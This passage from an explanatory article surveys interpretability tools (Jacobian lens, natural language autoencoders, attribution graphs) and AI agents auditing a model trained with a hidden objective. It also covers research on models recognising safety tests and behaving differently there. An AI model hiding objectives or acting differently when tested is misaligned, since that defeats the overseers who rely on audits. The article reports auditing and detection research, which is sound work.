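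The Jacobian lens is easier to inspect than the verbalizer, because anyone with the weights can redo the calculation that put a word on its list. But finding "spider" on the list doesn't explain how earlier layers identified the animal, or how later layers get from "spider" to eight legs. Explaining those steps still requires tracing a circuit.

### AI agents as auditors

If AI agents could do this research, the hours of human work would matter less. Anthropic has tested agents on the auditing game. In an earlier experiment, agents could find the hidden objective using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not using one trained on data without the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search the training data.

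Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained an autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder without the invented documents. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, even without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that agents without it succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

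The agents had some help they might not get in a real audit. The researchers trained the tool at a layer where Lindsey's team had already found a feature for reward-model biases, and a tool trained at a later layer didn't reveal the objective. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents. When the researchers gave agents only the part of the training data that contained those documents, the agents often found them almost immediately with a simple search, and the new tool brought no benefit.

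Another difficulty is that an agent may know the answer from published research, as GPT-5 did with the Mary and John circuit. Anthropic chose Sonnet 4.6 for the auditing game because that model didn't know of the paper describing the game. Such tests will become harder to design as newer models learn about more published cases.

AI systems already do some of the routine work. In the study of test recognition, an AI system graded the explanations and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of the 186 they had graded by hand. This makes it practical to search thousands of explanations for a pattern. Nobody in these experiments measured how much human time the agents saved. The success rates suggest that agents can occasionally find a hidden objective without help, but that an auditor who relied on a single run would usually miss it.

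### From one Claude to the next

The table compares each model's release date with the publication dates of results about it. Only the study on attribution graphs states how long people needed for each result.

| Result | Model and release date | Published | Interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Part of the computation behind one output |
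| Suppressing the recognition of tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | September 2025 | None | One influence on behaviour in safety tests |
| Natural language autoencoder | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Activations at one layer, with false details |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | July 2026 | 9 months | Concepts the model is ready to put into words |

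All but one of these intervals are longer than seven weeks. However, companies often keep a model in service long after a competitor overtakes it on Epoch AI's index. Publication dates also overstate the delay, since Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder on Opus 4.6 before releasing that model. By the time the Jacobian lens results came out, Anthropic had a newer Sonnet model than the one mainly studied, though the researchers also confirmed the main findings on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

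The discovery that Claude plans rhymes in advance shows how much can carry over from one model to the next. Lindsey's team found this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph. A year later, researchers using a natural language autoencoder found it in Opus 4.6 with the same couplet. They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" in an explanation, then used the autoencoder's second network to turn the edit into a change in activations. In about half of the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. At the start of a line, the Jacobian lens also shows a planned rhyme.

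The details carried over less well. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the activations at the line break with a version reconstructed from the edited explanation reliably produced "mouse". This worked at the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planning. The same replacement didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, where only the less direct method of adding the difference worked. Anyone intervening on the newer model still had to find out where and how to do it.

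Researchers have applied these methods to other models. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for building attribution graphs on models that anyone can download (Anthropic, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such models, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind. *J-Space*, an article from outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

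A method can cope with frequent new models if much of its result carries over (a high s in the investment formula) or if it takes little work to repeat (a low F). The Jacobian lens relies mainly on a low F. Its tables describe only one model, but recalculating them takes about 1,000 prompts and no separate training. A natural language autoencoder takes far more work to train. It appears to keep working on further-trained versions of the same model, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this closely.

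In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. By October 2026, researchers had found several real problems with interpretability, including the mistranslated training data and the effect of test recognition on Sonnet 4.5's scores. These successes don't show how many problems the researchers missed. In the auditing game, where the researchers knew what there was to find, agents with the new tool but no training data succeeded about one time in seven. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important safety problems. Anthropic's tools have improved since then, but the published results are still far from reliable detection.
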